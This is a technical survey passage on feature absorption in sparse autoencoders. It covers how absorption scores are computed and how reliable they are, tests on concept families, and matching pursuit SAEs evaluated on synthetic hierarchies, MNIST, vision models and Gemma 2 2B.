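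Let $p$ be the probe direction for a letter, scaled to length one, and let $a$ be the model's activation. A latent with value $f_i$ and decoder column $d_i$ contributes $f_i\, d_i \cdot p$ to that direction. Write $M$ for the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ for the total from other latents that contribute a positive amount. A word has a nonzero score only if the probe classifies it correctly, $M$ is less than $a \cdot p$ (the amount present in the activation), and $A$ is at least a chosen share of $a \cdot p$. The score is then

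$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Every other word scores zero. The mean absorption score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench charts usually plot one minus this number, so that higher is better.

Full absorption is an all-or-nothing alternative. An earlier release of the benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a version of it, and Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, report it alongside the mean score. In their version, a word counts as fully absorbed if all the main latents are essentially at zero and the largest other contributor $j$ satisfies

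$$\frac{f_j\, d_j \cdot p}{a \cdot p} \ge 0.4 \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(d_j, p) \ge 0.025$$

The settings for the mean score vary between papers. Dalili and Mahdavi allow at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1, and require them to supply at least 40% of the activation's projection. The SAEBench paper lists none of these limits.

As an invented example, take the word "stone" and suppose its activation has a projection of 10 on the S probe. Three latents are relevant. The "starts with S" latent has a cosine of 0.60 with the probe, the "stone" latent can have one of up to 0.12, and a latent for building materials happens to have one of 0.05. If the S latent fires at 6, the "stone" latent at 40 and the materials latent at 20, they contribute 3.6, 4.8 and 1.0. The table compares this case with one where the S latent works properly and one where it is silent:

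| Case | S latent | "Stone" latent | Materials latent | Mean score, SAEBench settings | Mean score, stricter settings | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S latent works | 8.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0 | No |
| S latent fires weakly | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.57 | No |
| S latent is silent | 0 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

In the middle row, the SAEBench score is $(4.8 + 1.0)/(3.6 + 4.8 + 1.0)$. The stricter settings leave out the materials latent because its cosine is too low, which gives $4.8/(3.6 + 4.8)$. This word does not count as full absorption, although the "stone" latent supplies more of the S direction than the S latent does.

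The top row is a false positive. The S latent works correctly, but it supplies slightly less of the S direction than the activation contains, and the materials latent overlaps slightly with that direction. Some such overlap is unavoidable under superposition. Its effect accumulates because the formula counts small positive contributions and leaves out negative ones that might cancel them. A mean score of 0.1 under the SAEBench settings therefore does not imply that a tenth of the words are absorbed.

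### What the change gains and what it loses

Without ablations, the measure works at every layer, can detect partial and shared absorption, and doesn't need a prompt that makes the model state the answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that it takes 26 minutes to run on an autoencoder with 16,000 latents using a single consumer graphics card, after 33 minutes of setup. This was fast enough for them to apply it to a suite of more than 200 autoencoders. They too found more absorption at lower L0 and, for nearly every design, in wider dictionaries.

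However, the score no longer measures whether the model uses the direction that the absorbing latent supplies. Dvořák looked for cases where this matters by running both kinds of measure on whether a word is capitalised, instead of on spelling. His projection test required one dominant substitute latent, so it was stricter than the SAEBench average. It flagged 12% of 130 cases, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation test found no absorption in any of the 727 candidate words on Gemma 2 2B or the 273 on Gemma 2 9B.

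The larger model judged capitalisation correctly 91% of the time, and the ablation test found absorption for spelling at the same layer, so neither an incapable model nor a broken test explains the zeros. Dvořák suggests that the autoencoder spreads capitalisation over several latents, which makes a single large projection weak evidence of absorption. The gap is small, and capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough cases to test properly. Still, it means projection scores on unfamiliar concepts need to be compared with a random-direction baseline.

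The original, ablation-based rate has a weakness too, because it partly reflects how well the model does the task. An ablation can only reveal a latent's role in an answer that the model actually produces. When Dvořák made the first-letter prompts harder, Gemma's accuracy fell from 97% to 53% and the ablation-based rate dropped from 3.0% to 1.1%, even though the autoencoder was the same. The projection-based rate stayed at around 60%.

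### From letters to families of concepts

Almost everything known about absorption in language models comes from spelling, which is an unusual kind of concept. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the projection measure to ten families of 4 to 16 members each: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They used words in ordinary text instead of a spelling prompt, and trained a probe to recognise the family from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller model than Gemma. In this setting, absorption means, for example, that a general weekday latent activates weakly or not at all on "Monday" while another latent supplies the weekday direction.

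They built the test to evaluate their own design, SASA, which replaces single latents with groups of six directions that switch on together. They compared it with three ordinary designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, whose training requires nested first portions of the dictionary to rebuild the input on their own. All the dictionaries had 24,576 columns. The mean absorption scores, in percent, were:

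| Design | Letters, L0 60 | Letters, L0 120 | Letters, L0 240 | Families, L0 60 | Families, L0 120 | Families, L0 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| SASA | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 45.7 |

The ordinary designs absorb families more than letters at every L0, so the problem extends beyond spelling. The low family scores for SASA are harder to interpret, because the test scores each SASA group as one unit but scores the other designs one latent at a time. A group of six directions can represent both "weekday" and the differences between the days, so it is less likely to stop firing on "Monday". When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups to two directions each, family absorption at an L0 of 120 rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close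 to the Matryoshka figure.

The letter scores on GPT-2 conflict with the Gemma results in two ways. Absorption falls as L0 rises on Gemma, but on GPT-2 it rises for all four designs. Karvonen and colleagues found that, at typical L0 values on Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs had the least first-letter absorption of the designs they tested, but on GPT-2 they have the most. The experiments differ in model, layer, training data and thresholds, and nobody has isolated the cause. The full absorption scores do not resolve the conflict, because as L0 rises from 60 to 240, they fall from 22.0% to 17.8% for TopK but rise from 14.8% to 28.1% for BatchTopK.

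### How far to trust a score

The thresholds matter more than the original paper suggests. In the GPT-2 results, TopK at an L0 of 60 has a mean letter absorption of 11.6% but a full absorption of 22.0%. The mean should be at least as high as full absorption, because each fully absorbed word should count as a whole point in the mean score. It is probably lower because the two scores use different cosine cut-offs. According to Chanin and colleagues, absorbing latents on Gemma typically have a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15 with the probe. The mean score's cut-off of 0.1 excludes many of them, while the full absorption cut-off of 0.025 includes them.

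Papers also use different settings under the same name. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes another autoencoder design, gives the original SAEBench settings as a minimum cosine of 0.025 and a minimum share of 0.4. These match SAEBench's 2024 release, but the 2025 SAEBench paper lists −1 and 0, which impose no minimum. Anyone comparing absorption scores from two papers has to check that both used the same settings.

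Another concern is that the score averages over only 26 letters, which are closely related features. Chanin and colleagues found large variation in which letters each autoencoder absorbed. The L0 with the best F1 also differed by letter. It was around 30 to 50 for some letters, and the lowest value available for rare letters such as Z. A design change might therefore help with common letters and harm rare ones while barely affecting the average. Results also vary between training runs. On concept families, the TopK score of 52.7% has a standard deviation of 18 points over three random seeds.

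Adding more concepts is slow because each one needs labels. The post *looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes avoiding labels by searching for pairs of latents that have a similar causal effect but never fire on the same token. The method did not work in practice.

A low absorption score can also result from poor training. In the 2024 release of SAEBench, autoencoders with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty appeared to absorb less than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method, the same design absorbed the most. They attribute the earlier result to a high proportion of dead latents, which never fire on any input. Presumably, a dictionary with few working latents has few narrow ones that could fire in place of a general one. Any claim of reduced absorption therefore needs evidence that the dictionary still represents the narrow concepts.

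Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the other SAEBench tests. Two of them delete latents and measure the effect on probes. When these tests deleted many latents, autoencoders scored lower the longer they had trained, and Chanin recommends abandoning both tests. The rest were noisier than researchers had assumed. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three random seeds, only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly greater than chance, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

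Chanin, who had helped write the absorption test, left it out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than rating an autoencoder's overall quality. The episode with dead latents shows that this is a fair reason, but it means the absorption score didn't receive the checks that the other tests did. For those tests, Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times to find the smallest difference in score that could be trusted, and no such figure exists for absorption. The most reliable test in the audit was a later variant of SAEBench's k-sparse probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of the original 5. This suggests that a trustworthy absorption score would need far more concepts than 26 letters.

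### Pursuit encoders and transcoders

Karvonen and colleagues developed their measure on seven SAE designs that all compute their latents in a single pass and reconstruct their own input. Most of the measure also works for a matching pursuit SAE. The probe depends only on the language model, the search for main latents requires only latent values, and projections require only decoder columns. Ablation is also well defined if it is done after the encoder has selected all its latents, so that the remaining latents keep their values.

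The absorption measures can disagree about a pursuit encoder because it picks latents in sequence. Suppose it starts on "short" with a latent that supplies most of the S direction. If enough of that direction remains, it may later pick the "starts with S" latent at a low value. Neither full absorption nor the original rate would count this word, because both require the "starts with S" latent to be inactive. The mean score would count most of it. A pursuit encoder could therefore look much better than a threshold-based one on the two all-or-nothing measures and no better on the mean score, while its "starts with S" latent still detected the first letter poorly.

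The bias could also run in the other direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in artificial data that matching pursuit SAEs use the noise from overlapping features to improve reconstruction. Latents that a pursuit encoder picks for this reason may happen to overlap with the probe, and without a minimum cosine or share, the SAEBench formula counts each positive overlap as absorption. A fair comparison would match L0, report both mean and full absorption, and recompute the mean score with stricter cut-offs.

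Transcoders read one set of activations and predict another. The projection measure compares decoder columns with a probe, so the probe has to be trained on the activations that the decoder predicts. In a typical transcoder, these are the output of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The MLP adds this output to the residual stream, which can already carry the first letter, so the output itself may contain little information about it. The probe would then classify fewer words correctly, and the score would be based on a smaller and possibly unusual set of words. A probe trained on the MLP's input would detect the letter more easily, but it would be the wrong probe to compare with decoder columns, which describe the output.

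A skip transcoder's linear path can supply part of the letter's direction without activating any latent. If that part is large, the other latents may fall short of the 40% needed for full absorption even when the general "starts with S" latent does not activate. The word would then count as free of absorption, although a detector based on that latent would still miss it.

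## Matching pursuit on a synthetic tree of twenty concepts

Mallat and Zhang published matching pursuit in 1993 as a way to approximate a signal with a few elements of a dictionary, chosen one at a time. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) used it as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (MP-SAE) because they expected it to separate parent concepts from their children better than a threshold-based encoder does. Their main evidence is a test on artificial data with a tree of twenty concepts. The MP-SAE recovered the whole tree as long as siblings were not too similar, while the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption.

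Overlapping directions interfere with each other, so threshold-based encoders work best when all the directions in the dictionary are nearly at right angles. Costa and colleagues argue that hierarchies violate this condition because siblings such as "bird" and "mammal" may overlap heavily, although concepts at different levels should not overlap at all. They say they chose matching pursuit because its assumptions match this structure, not to propose a "superior" architecture, and they warn that it may suit flat or entangled concepts poorly.

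### Orthogonal across levels

Costa and colleagues call this property conditional orthogonality. If $\ell(i)$ is the level of concept $i$ in the hierarchy and $d_i$ is its direction, a dictionary is conditionally orthogonal when

$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j)$$

The definition puts no limit on the overlap between concepts at the same level.

The idea comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied the last step of a language model, which compares a vector for the text so far with a vector $g(y)$ for every word $y$ in the vocabulary. Adding a vector $v$ to the text's vector changes the log-odds between two words by $v \cdot (g(y_1) - g(y_0))$. A good vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. It must therefore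 be orthogonal to the difference between "bird" and "mammal". For a parent with vector $\ell_w$ and a child with vector $\ell_z$, a related result is

$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0$$

A child concept's vector, such as the one for "bird", is the vector of its parent, "animal", plus a refinement that distinguishes the two. The parent's vector is orthogonal to this refinement but not to the child's vector.

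Costa and colleagues' definition, which they present as a paraphrase of this result, agrees with it only if the child's direction in the dictionary is the refinement. If the refinement is as long as the parent's vector, the full "bird" vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "animal". This full vector is the decoder column of a fully absorbed latent in the two-feature proof. Park and colleagues point out that SAE latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would have strongly aligned directions that are hard to disentangle, whereas "animal" plus a set of differences would separate cleanly. To avoid absorption, an SAE has to learn the refinement, a direction that never occurs without its parent.

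The evidence for this geometry is mixed. Park and colleagues estimated vectors in the language model Gemma-2B for 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" shifted the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average. It shifted the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06 on average, although the standard deviation across pairs was 1.2.

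Before measuring angles, they rescale the space so that word vectors vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post challenging an earlier version of the work, argues that whitening makes almost everything orthogonal in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The post reports similar patterns for opposite emotions, categories made of random objects, and word vectors from an untrained model.

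The later conference version by Park and colleagues addresses part of this objection with a control. They shuffled the word vectors and estimated parent and child from separately drawn samples of words. The orthogonality held for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, also conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real, but only approximate. They derive it from related words appearing near each other more often, and they find it in simple word embeddings as well as in Gemma, so it need not come from a mechanism in the model for handling hierarchies.

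Park and colleagues' method also works only at the last layer, whereas researchers often train SAEs on middle layers. Conditional orthogonality is a reasonable way to build test data, but nobody has shown that it holds for the activations SAEs usually take as input.

### The algorithm, line by line

An MP-SAE has a bias $b$ and a dictionary of columns $d_1, \dots, d_p$, each of length one. It encodes an activation $a$ as follows:

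1. Set the residual to $r_0 = a - b$, the reconstruction to $\hat{a}_0 = b$ and every latent value to 0. The residual is the part of the activation that the latents have not yet explained, and it has nothing to do with the residual stream.
2. Find the latent whose column has the largest dot product with the residual: $j = \arg\max_i \, d_i \cdot r_{t-1}$.
3. Use that dot product as the size of the latent's contribution: $c_t = d_j \cdot r_{t-1}$.
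4. Add the contribution to the reconstruction: $\hat{a}_t = \hat{a}_{t-1} + c_t d_j$.
5. Subtract it from the residual: $r_t = r_{t-1} - c_t d_j$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until a stopping rule applies, such as a fixed number of steps $T$. A latent's final value is the sum of its contributions, because the algorithm can pick the same latent more than once.

The original algorithm compares the absolute values of the dot products in step 2. This version compares the signed values, so it will not pick a latent that points away from the residual if another latent has a positive dot product with the residual.

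Suppose two decoder columns have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the activation equals the first column. A TopK encoder that scores latents with their decoder columns gives them scores of 1 and 0.9. With $k = 2$ it keeps both, and the output is almost twice as long as the activation. Matching pursuit picks the first column and subtracts it, which leaves a residual of zero. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) proposes a one-pass design and describes its scoring as the first step of matching pursuit applied to all latents at once. Matching pursuit is slower because $k$ selections require $k$ passes in sequence.

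The guarantee that Costa and colleagues emphasise is that each residual is orthogonal to the latent the algorithm has just picked. The proof takes one line. Taking the dot product of step 5 with $d_j$ gives

$$d_j \cdot r_t = d_j \cdot r_{t-1} - c_t\,(d_j \cdot d_j) = c_t - c_t = 0$$

The second equality holds because $d_j$ has length one. If its length were $s$, a share $1 - s^2$ of the dot product would remain. This matters because, according to *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, the reference code starts the columns at length one but does not keep them there during training.

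Orthogonality also means that every step shortens the residual or leaves it unchanged:

$$\|r_t\|^2 = \|r_{t-1}\|^2 - c_t^2$$

An MP-SAE can therefore take more steps than it took in training without making the reconstruction worse.

The guarantee holds only for the most recent pick. After the next step, the residual's dot product with $d_j$ becomes $-c_{t+1}(d_{j'} \cdot d_j)$, where $j'$ is the new pick. This is zero only if the two columns are orthogonal or the contribution $c_{t+1}$ is zero. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant that requires more computation, keeps the residual orthogonal to every earlier pick. Costa and colleagues observed that MP-SAE residuals were often nearly orthogonal to all earlier picks anyway.

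Matching pursuit behaves as hoped on a hierarchy if it selects the parent's latent first. Once the algorithm has subtracted "animal", the remainder contains no "animal" component, so the next latent only has to describe what makes the animal a bird. But nothing in the algorithm requires it to select the parent's latent first.

### Eleven parents and nine children

Costa and colleagues adapted their test from a benchmark other researchers built for Matryoshka SAEs. It has twenty features in twenty dimensions. Eleven are parents, and three of them have three children each.

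Each of the eight childless parents appears on 5% of inputs, and each of the other three on 20%. Parents never appear together, and these shares add up to 100%, so every input contains exactly one parent. When a parent with children is present, each of its children appears with probability 20%, and never alongside a sibling. The average number of features per input is then

$$8 \times 0.05 + 3 \times 0.2 + 3 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 = 1.36$$

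The strength of each active feature comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

All twenty directions start at right angles to one another. To make siblings more similar, the researchers mix some of each feature's siblings into its direction, then rescale it to length one. The eleven parents count as siblings of one another. Parents and children remain orthogonal, so the true dictionary is always conditionally orthogonal.

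The researchers compared the MP-SAE with ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, training each on 15,000 batches of 200 inputs. They held the other three to an L0 of 1.36, the true average. The MP-SAE had no L0 target. According to the appendix, it kept picking latents until the residual's length fell below 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing.

Two errors measure how well a learned dictionary matches the true one. The flat error compares the similarity between concepts at the same level with its true value. The hierarchical error measures similarity between concepts at different levels, where there should be none. Costa and colleagues report the median over ten runs.

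ReLU and BatchTopK did better on flat error and worse on hierarchical error, and Matryoshka did the reverse. The MP-SAE passed through three regimes as siblings became more similar. At low to moderate similarity, it recovered both kinds of structure. Beyond that, both errors rose. At the highest similarity, it gave up the relationships between siblings to keep the levels separate. The appendix describes four settings in detail:

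| Similarity between siblings | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absorption | Sometimes no absorption, but siblings point partly away from each other | Exact recovery |
| 0.3 | Absorption, with some sibling similarity recovered | Inconsistent, with sibling similarity mostly missing | Exact recovery |
| 0.6 | Absorption, with some sibling similarity recovered | Sibling similarity missing | Levels mostly separate, with some sibling similarity recovered |
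| 0.9 | Poor, with some similarity between children recovered | Poor | Levels favoured, with one child latent per parent |

Exact recovery means the MP-SAE found the right directions, activated the right latents and gave them the right values. In the last row, it used one child latent for each parent instead of three, so it separated the levels better but captured the narrow concepts less well.

The ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed partial absorption. When siblings had no similarity, both activated the correct latents, but the parent latent's activation was too low whenever a child was present. An all-or-nothing measure of absorption would not have detected this.

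### The same parent and child under pursuit

The tree results show that an MP-SAE can learn a clean dictionary, but not that its encoder rules out an absorbed one. The two-feature case from the absorption proof is enough to check this. Let the parent $f_1$ and the child $f_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors. The clean dictionary is $\{f_1, f_2\}$. The absorbed dictionary is $\{f_1, (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}\}$, where the child's column contains parent and child in equal amounts.

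Working through the algorithm by hand gives these results:

| Input | Dictionary | First pick | Second pick | Parent's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | Clean | Parent at 1 | None | 1 |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | Clean | Parent at 1 | Child at 1 | 1 |
| $f_1$ | Merged | Parent at 1 | None | 1 |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | Merged | Merged latent at 1.41 | None | 0 |
| $1.25 f_1 + f_2$ | Merged | Merged latent at 1.59 | Parent at 0.125 | 0.125 |
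| $0.75 f_1 + f_2$ | Merged | Merged latent at 1.24 | None | 0 |

On $f_1 + f_2$, matching pursuit takes two steps with the clean dictionary. With the merged dictionary, it picks the merged latent first, because that latent scores 1.41 and the parent's scores 1. Subtracting the merged latent's contribution leaves nothing, so the parent's latent never fires even though the parent is present at full strength. This is full absorption, and the reconstruction is still perfect with one latent instead of two.

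When the parent is stronger than the child, absorption is only partial. For $1.25 f_1 + f_2$, the merged latent leaves a residual of $0.125 f_1 - 0.125 f_2$, so the parent's latent fires at 0.125, a tenth of the parent's true strength. In general, if the parent has strength $x$ and the child has strength $y$, the parent's latent fires at $(x - y)/2$ when $x > y$ and does not fire otherwise. This formula applies when the algorithm picks the merged latent first, which it does if $y$ is more than about $0.41x$.

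The orthogonality guarantee holds in every row. For example, the residual $0.125 f_1 - 0.125 f_2$ has a dot product of zero with $f_1 + f_2$. The proof applies to any dictionary with unit-length columns, whether or not those columns correspond to separate features, so the guarantee alone does not rule out absorption. The guarantee also doesn't make the algorithm pick general latents before specific ones, because matching pursuit picks the latent that explains the most, which on $f_1 + f_2$ is the merged one.

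Matching pursuit suppresses the parent's latent through subtraction, whereas a threshold-based encoder uses a negative weight. Subtracting the merged column also removes the parent direction, so nothing is left for the parent's latent to detect.

A one-pass SAE with shared encoder and decoder weights behaves differently. Given $f_1 + f_2$ and the merged dictionary, it would activate both latents and output $2f_1 + f_2$, which contains the parent twice. That error discourages merging. Matching pursuit avoids the error, so merging doesn't incur this penalty.

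### What the stopping rule does to the incentive

Training an MP-SAE need not lead to the merged dictionary just because the encoder permits it. The benefit depends on how many steps the encoder may take. The tree's distribution of strengths, with parent and child varying independently, gives these average squared errors on inputs that contain both:

| Steps allowed | Clean dictionary | Merged dictionary |
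|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.06 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0.05 |

With one step, a clean dictionary has to leave out either the parent or the child, so merging them reduces the error about thirtyfold. With two steps, the clean dictionary reconstructs everything, but the merged dictionary still leaves some error. Its single column fixes the ratio of parent to child, and the signed selection rule prevents it from correcting all of the mismatch.

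The MP-SAE in the tree test could take at least two steps on any input that needed them, and the appendix describes no penalty for using more latents. Under those conditions, the clean dictionary has the lowest reconstruction error, so the test removed the MP-SAE's main incentive for absorption. Limiting the MP-SAE to fewer steps than there are features would make the test harder and more informative.

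The comparison with the other designs is uneven for the same reason. An L0 of 1.36 also allowed them to learn a clean dictionary, but their training objectives did little to discourage merging. The ReLU design's L1 penalty favours merging, as the two-feature proof shows. BatchTopK has no such penalty, but its separate encoder can compensate exactly for a partly merged column, so partial absorption need not increase its error.

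Shared weights could also explain the MP-SAE's success, since it was the only design in the comparison that used the same weights for encoding and decoding. Shared weights alone eliminated absorption in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, though apparently not on Gemma 2 2B, according to *Broken Latents*. Costa and colleagues did not include a one-pass SAE with shared weights, so the tree test cannot show how much of the improvement came from picking latents in sequence.

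### Handwritten digits

A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), compares the MP-SAE with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK designs on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. With 1,000 latents, the MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than the other designs at every sparsity level tested, although it had about half as many parameters because it has no encoder matrix. With ten active latents per image, it also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other designs levelled off.

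The latents that the MP-SAE used most often looked like pen strokes. Those with the highest average values looked like whole digits, and the algorithm tended to pick them early. In one example, a zero with an extra stroke inside it, the first two latents reproduced the overall shape and later ones refined the outline. Costa and colleagues interpret this coarse-to-fine order as a sign of hierarchy.

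But a coarse latent is different from a parent's latent. A whole-digit column combines many strokes that usually occur together, and matching pursuit picks it first because it explains more of the image than any single stroke. It picks the merged column first in the two-feature example for the same reason. MNIST has no parent and child labels to show whether a general latent fails to fire when it should, so the experiment supports the claim about reconstruction much more strongly than the claim about hierarchy.

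### Vision models and the Babel score

Costa and colleagues then trained SAEs on the final layers of four vision models, SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT, using about 1.3 million images from ImageNet. Each dictionary had 25 times as many columns as the activations had dimensions. On all four models, the MP-SAE explained more of the variation in the activations than the other designs at similar L0.

To study overlap, they used the Babel function, which adds up the similarities between one column and a group of $r$ others and reports the worst case in the dictionary:

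$$\mu_1(r) = \max_{|S| = r} \; \max_{j \notin S} \; \sum_{i \in S} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

With $r = 1$, this is the highest absolute cosine similarity between any two columns. A low score means little redundancy. The MP-SAE dictionaries had higher scores than the others, but the latents active together on the same input had lower scores. The ordinary SAEs showed the opposite pattern.

Costa and colleagues take this as evidence that pursuit encourages conditional orthogonality, but absorption can produce the same pattern. In the two-feature example, the clean dictionary has a Babel score of 0 at $r = 1$ and the merged one has a score of 0.71. However, the merged dictionary uses only one latent at a time on the inputs $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, so its overlapping latents are never active together. An absorbed parent and child would therefore give a high score for the whole dictionary and a low score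 for the latents selected for each input. Other kinds of overlap would do the same, so the Babel scores neither establish nor rule out absorption in the vision dictionaries.

The vision experiments provide clearer evidence for a practical advantage. Allowing more latents per input after training steadily improved the MP-SAE's reconstruction, as the proof predicts. TopK's reconstruction often got worse beyond the number used in training, and ReLU's levelled off. On models that represent images and captions in a shared space, the MP-SAE also learned more latents that responded to both, whereas ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for images and captions.

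### A first look at language

Costa and colleagues describe the language results in their appendix as preliminary. They used a four-layer model with about a million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They trained ReLU, TopK and MP-SAE dictionaries on the model's residual stream after the second layer, each with an L0 of 100 and four times as many latents as the stream had dimensions.

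Reconstruction followed the same pattern as in the vision models. After enough training, the MP-SAE's error kept falling as the number of latents used grew past 100, while TopK's error rose sharply. The Babel scores also matched the vision results, with more overlap across the MP-SAE's dictionary but less among the latents active together.

Costa and colleagues measured the variety of latent combinations with the effective rank, which is high when latents fire in many different combinations and low when the same few recur. On the vision models, the MP-SAE's effective rank kept growing as it used more latents. On TinyStories, it rose and then fell, which they attribute to growing redundancy.

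They did not test whether general latents stayed inactive when narrower ones were active. The MP-SAE also used a fixed number of latents per token, unlike in the tree test. If a token contains more features than that limit allows, merging a parent with its child becomes worthwhile again, so the exact recovery on the tree is weak evidence about absorption in a language model.

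## Matching pursuit autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B

In December 2025, Chanin trained matching pursuit SAEs on Gemma 2 2B to test whether they reduce absorption in a language model, as the results on the artificial tree had suggested. They absorbed much more than the threshold-based autoencoders in the same comparison, as measured by the SAEBench score, and also reconstructed the model's activations better. These results are consistent, because merging a parent with its child is one way to reconstruct more with the same number of latents.

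### Seven autoencoders at one layer

Chanin trained seven autoencoders, each with about 32,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The training data for each was the same 300 million tokens from The Pile, a large text dataset. All seven autoencoders are available for download from Hugging Face's *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*.

Three of the seven use matching pursuit. Chanin trained them with SAELens, an open-source library. Its manual, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, adds a maximum number of steps to the two stopping rules from the tree test, which end the encoding once the residual is short enough or the encoder picks the same latent again. Chanin used these settings:

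| Matching pursuit SAE | Residual threshold | Maximum steps | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, sparser | 50 | 300 | about 85 |
| Adaptive, denser | 30 | 400 | about 265 |
| Fixed number of steps | None | 85 | 85 |

The adaptive versions take more steps on some tokens than on others. The fixed version takes 85 steps on every token, like the encoder in the Kempner Institute's *Matching Pursuit SAE (MpSAE)*.

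The other four autoencoders were controls, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE at each of the two L0 values. The nested portions of the Matryoshka dictionaries had 2,048 and 8,192 latents.

### Better reconstruction, worse latents

Chanin compared the designs on three measures. Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. The k-sparse probing test, with more than 140 datasets, measures how well one latent or sixteen latents can detect a labeled concept. The third measure was the SAEBench absorption score. The ranking was:

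| Measure | Matching pursuit | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Probing with 1 latent | Worst | Better | Better |
| Probing with 16 latents | Worst | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Most | Middle | Least |

At an L0 of 85, the fixed version reconstructed activations slightly better than the adaptive one.

The probing results are relevant to absorption because a general latent that fails to fire on some examples of its concept detects that concept poorly. A probe with sixteen latents can fill some of these gaps with narrower latents. The matching pursuit SAEs still trailed "by a notable margin" with sixteen, so either there were too many gaps to fill or the latents also had other faults.

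These results come from one training run per setting, at one layer of one model, and Chanin says they are not a rigorous analysis. The probing result with one latent is probably the most reliable. In the later audit of SAEBench, Chanin found that an accuracy difference of 0.004 on a very similar test was too large to be noise from rerunning the test on the same autoencoder. The audit also used artificial data with known features to check the probing scores of 35 autoencoders, including seven matching pursuit SAEs. Those whose columns better matched the true features tended to score higher. With sixteen latents, however, the test could not reliably rank similar Matryoshka SAEs, because a different one scored highest for each of three training seeds.

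Chanin does not recommend matching pursuit SAEs as a first choice for interpreting language models, but considers them promising for research into new designs.

### Why training takes a day

A standard SAE took about 2 hours to train on an Nvidia H100 GPU, and an adaptive matching pursuit SAE took about 24. Without a residual threshold and a limit on steps, training could easily take more than 100 hours.

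A standard encoder compares the activation with every latent once. At this layer an activation has 2,304 entries, so 32,000 latents require about 75 million multiplications per token. Matching pursuit repeats this comparison at every step, because each step changes the residual, so 85 steps require more than 6 billion multiplications. The steps must also run one after another, which makes poor use of a GPU's ability to do many calculations at once.

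Training time depends more on the maximum number of steps than on the average. The fixed version, with 85 steps, trained more than three times faster than the adaptive version, which averaged about 85 steps but could take up to 300.

Matching pursuit's compute requirements limit the evidence, because researchers often train SAEs on more than a billion tokens, and repeating a day-long run with several random seeds takes a lot of compute. Using a latent as a detector also takes more compute. A threshold-based encoder can compute a single latent on its own, but a pursuit encoder has to run the whole sequence of selections, because each latent's value depends on earlier picks.

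### Decoder columns shorter than one

Like the original code, SAELens does not keep the decoder columns at unit length. In the sparser matching pursuit SAEs, the columns shrank below unit length during training.

A step with a column of length $s$ removes a fraction $s^2$ of the residual's component along that column. At $s = 0.9$, it removes 81% and leaves 19%, so the orthogonality guarantee in *From Flat to Hierarchical* does not hold exactly for these autoencoders. The residual still never gets longer if $s$ is below about 1.41.

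Chanin was unsure whether the shorter columns were a fault or a useful way to reduce interference. They could help when features overlap. For example, if two features of strength 1 have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.2, the dot product of the activation with the first direction is 1.2, because it includes some of the second feature. A column of length 1 would therefore subtract 1.2 units of the first feature instead of 1, while a column of length 0.91 would subtract almost exactly 1. But once the first feature is gone, a second column of length 0.91 would remove only 83% of the second feature. Shorter columns thus reduce the error in early subtractions but increase it in later ones.

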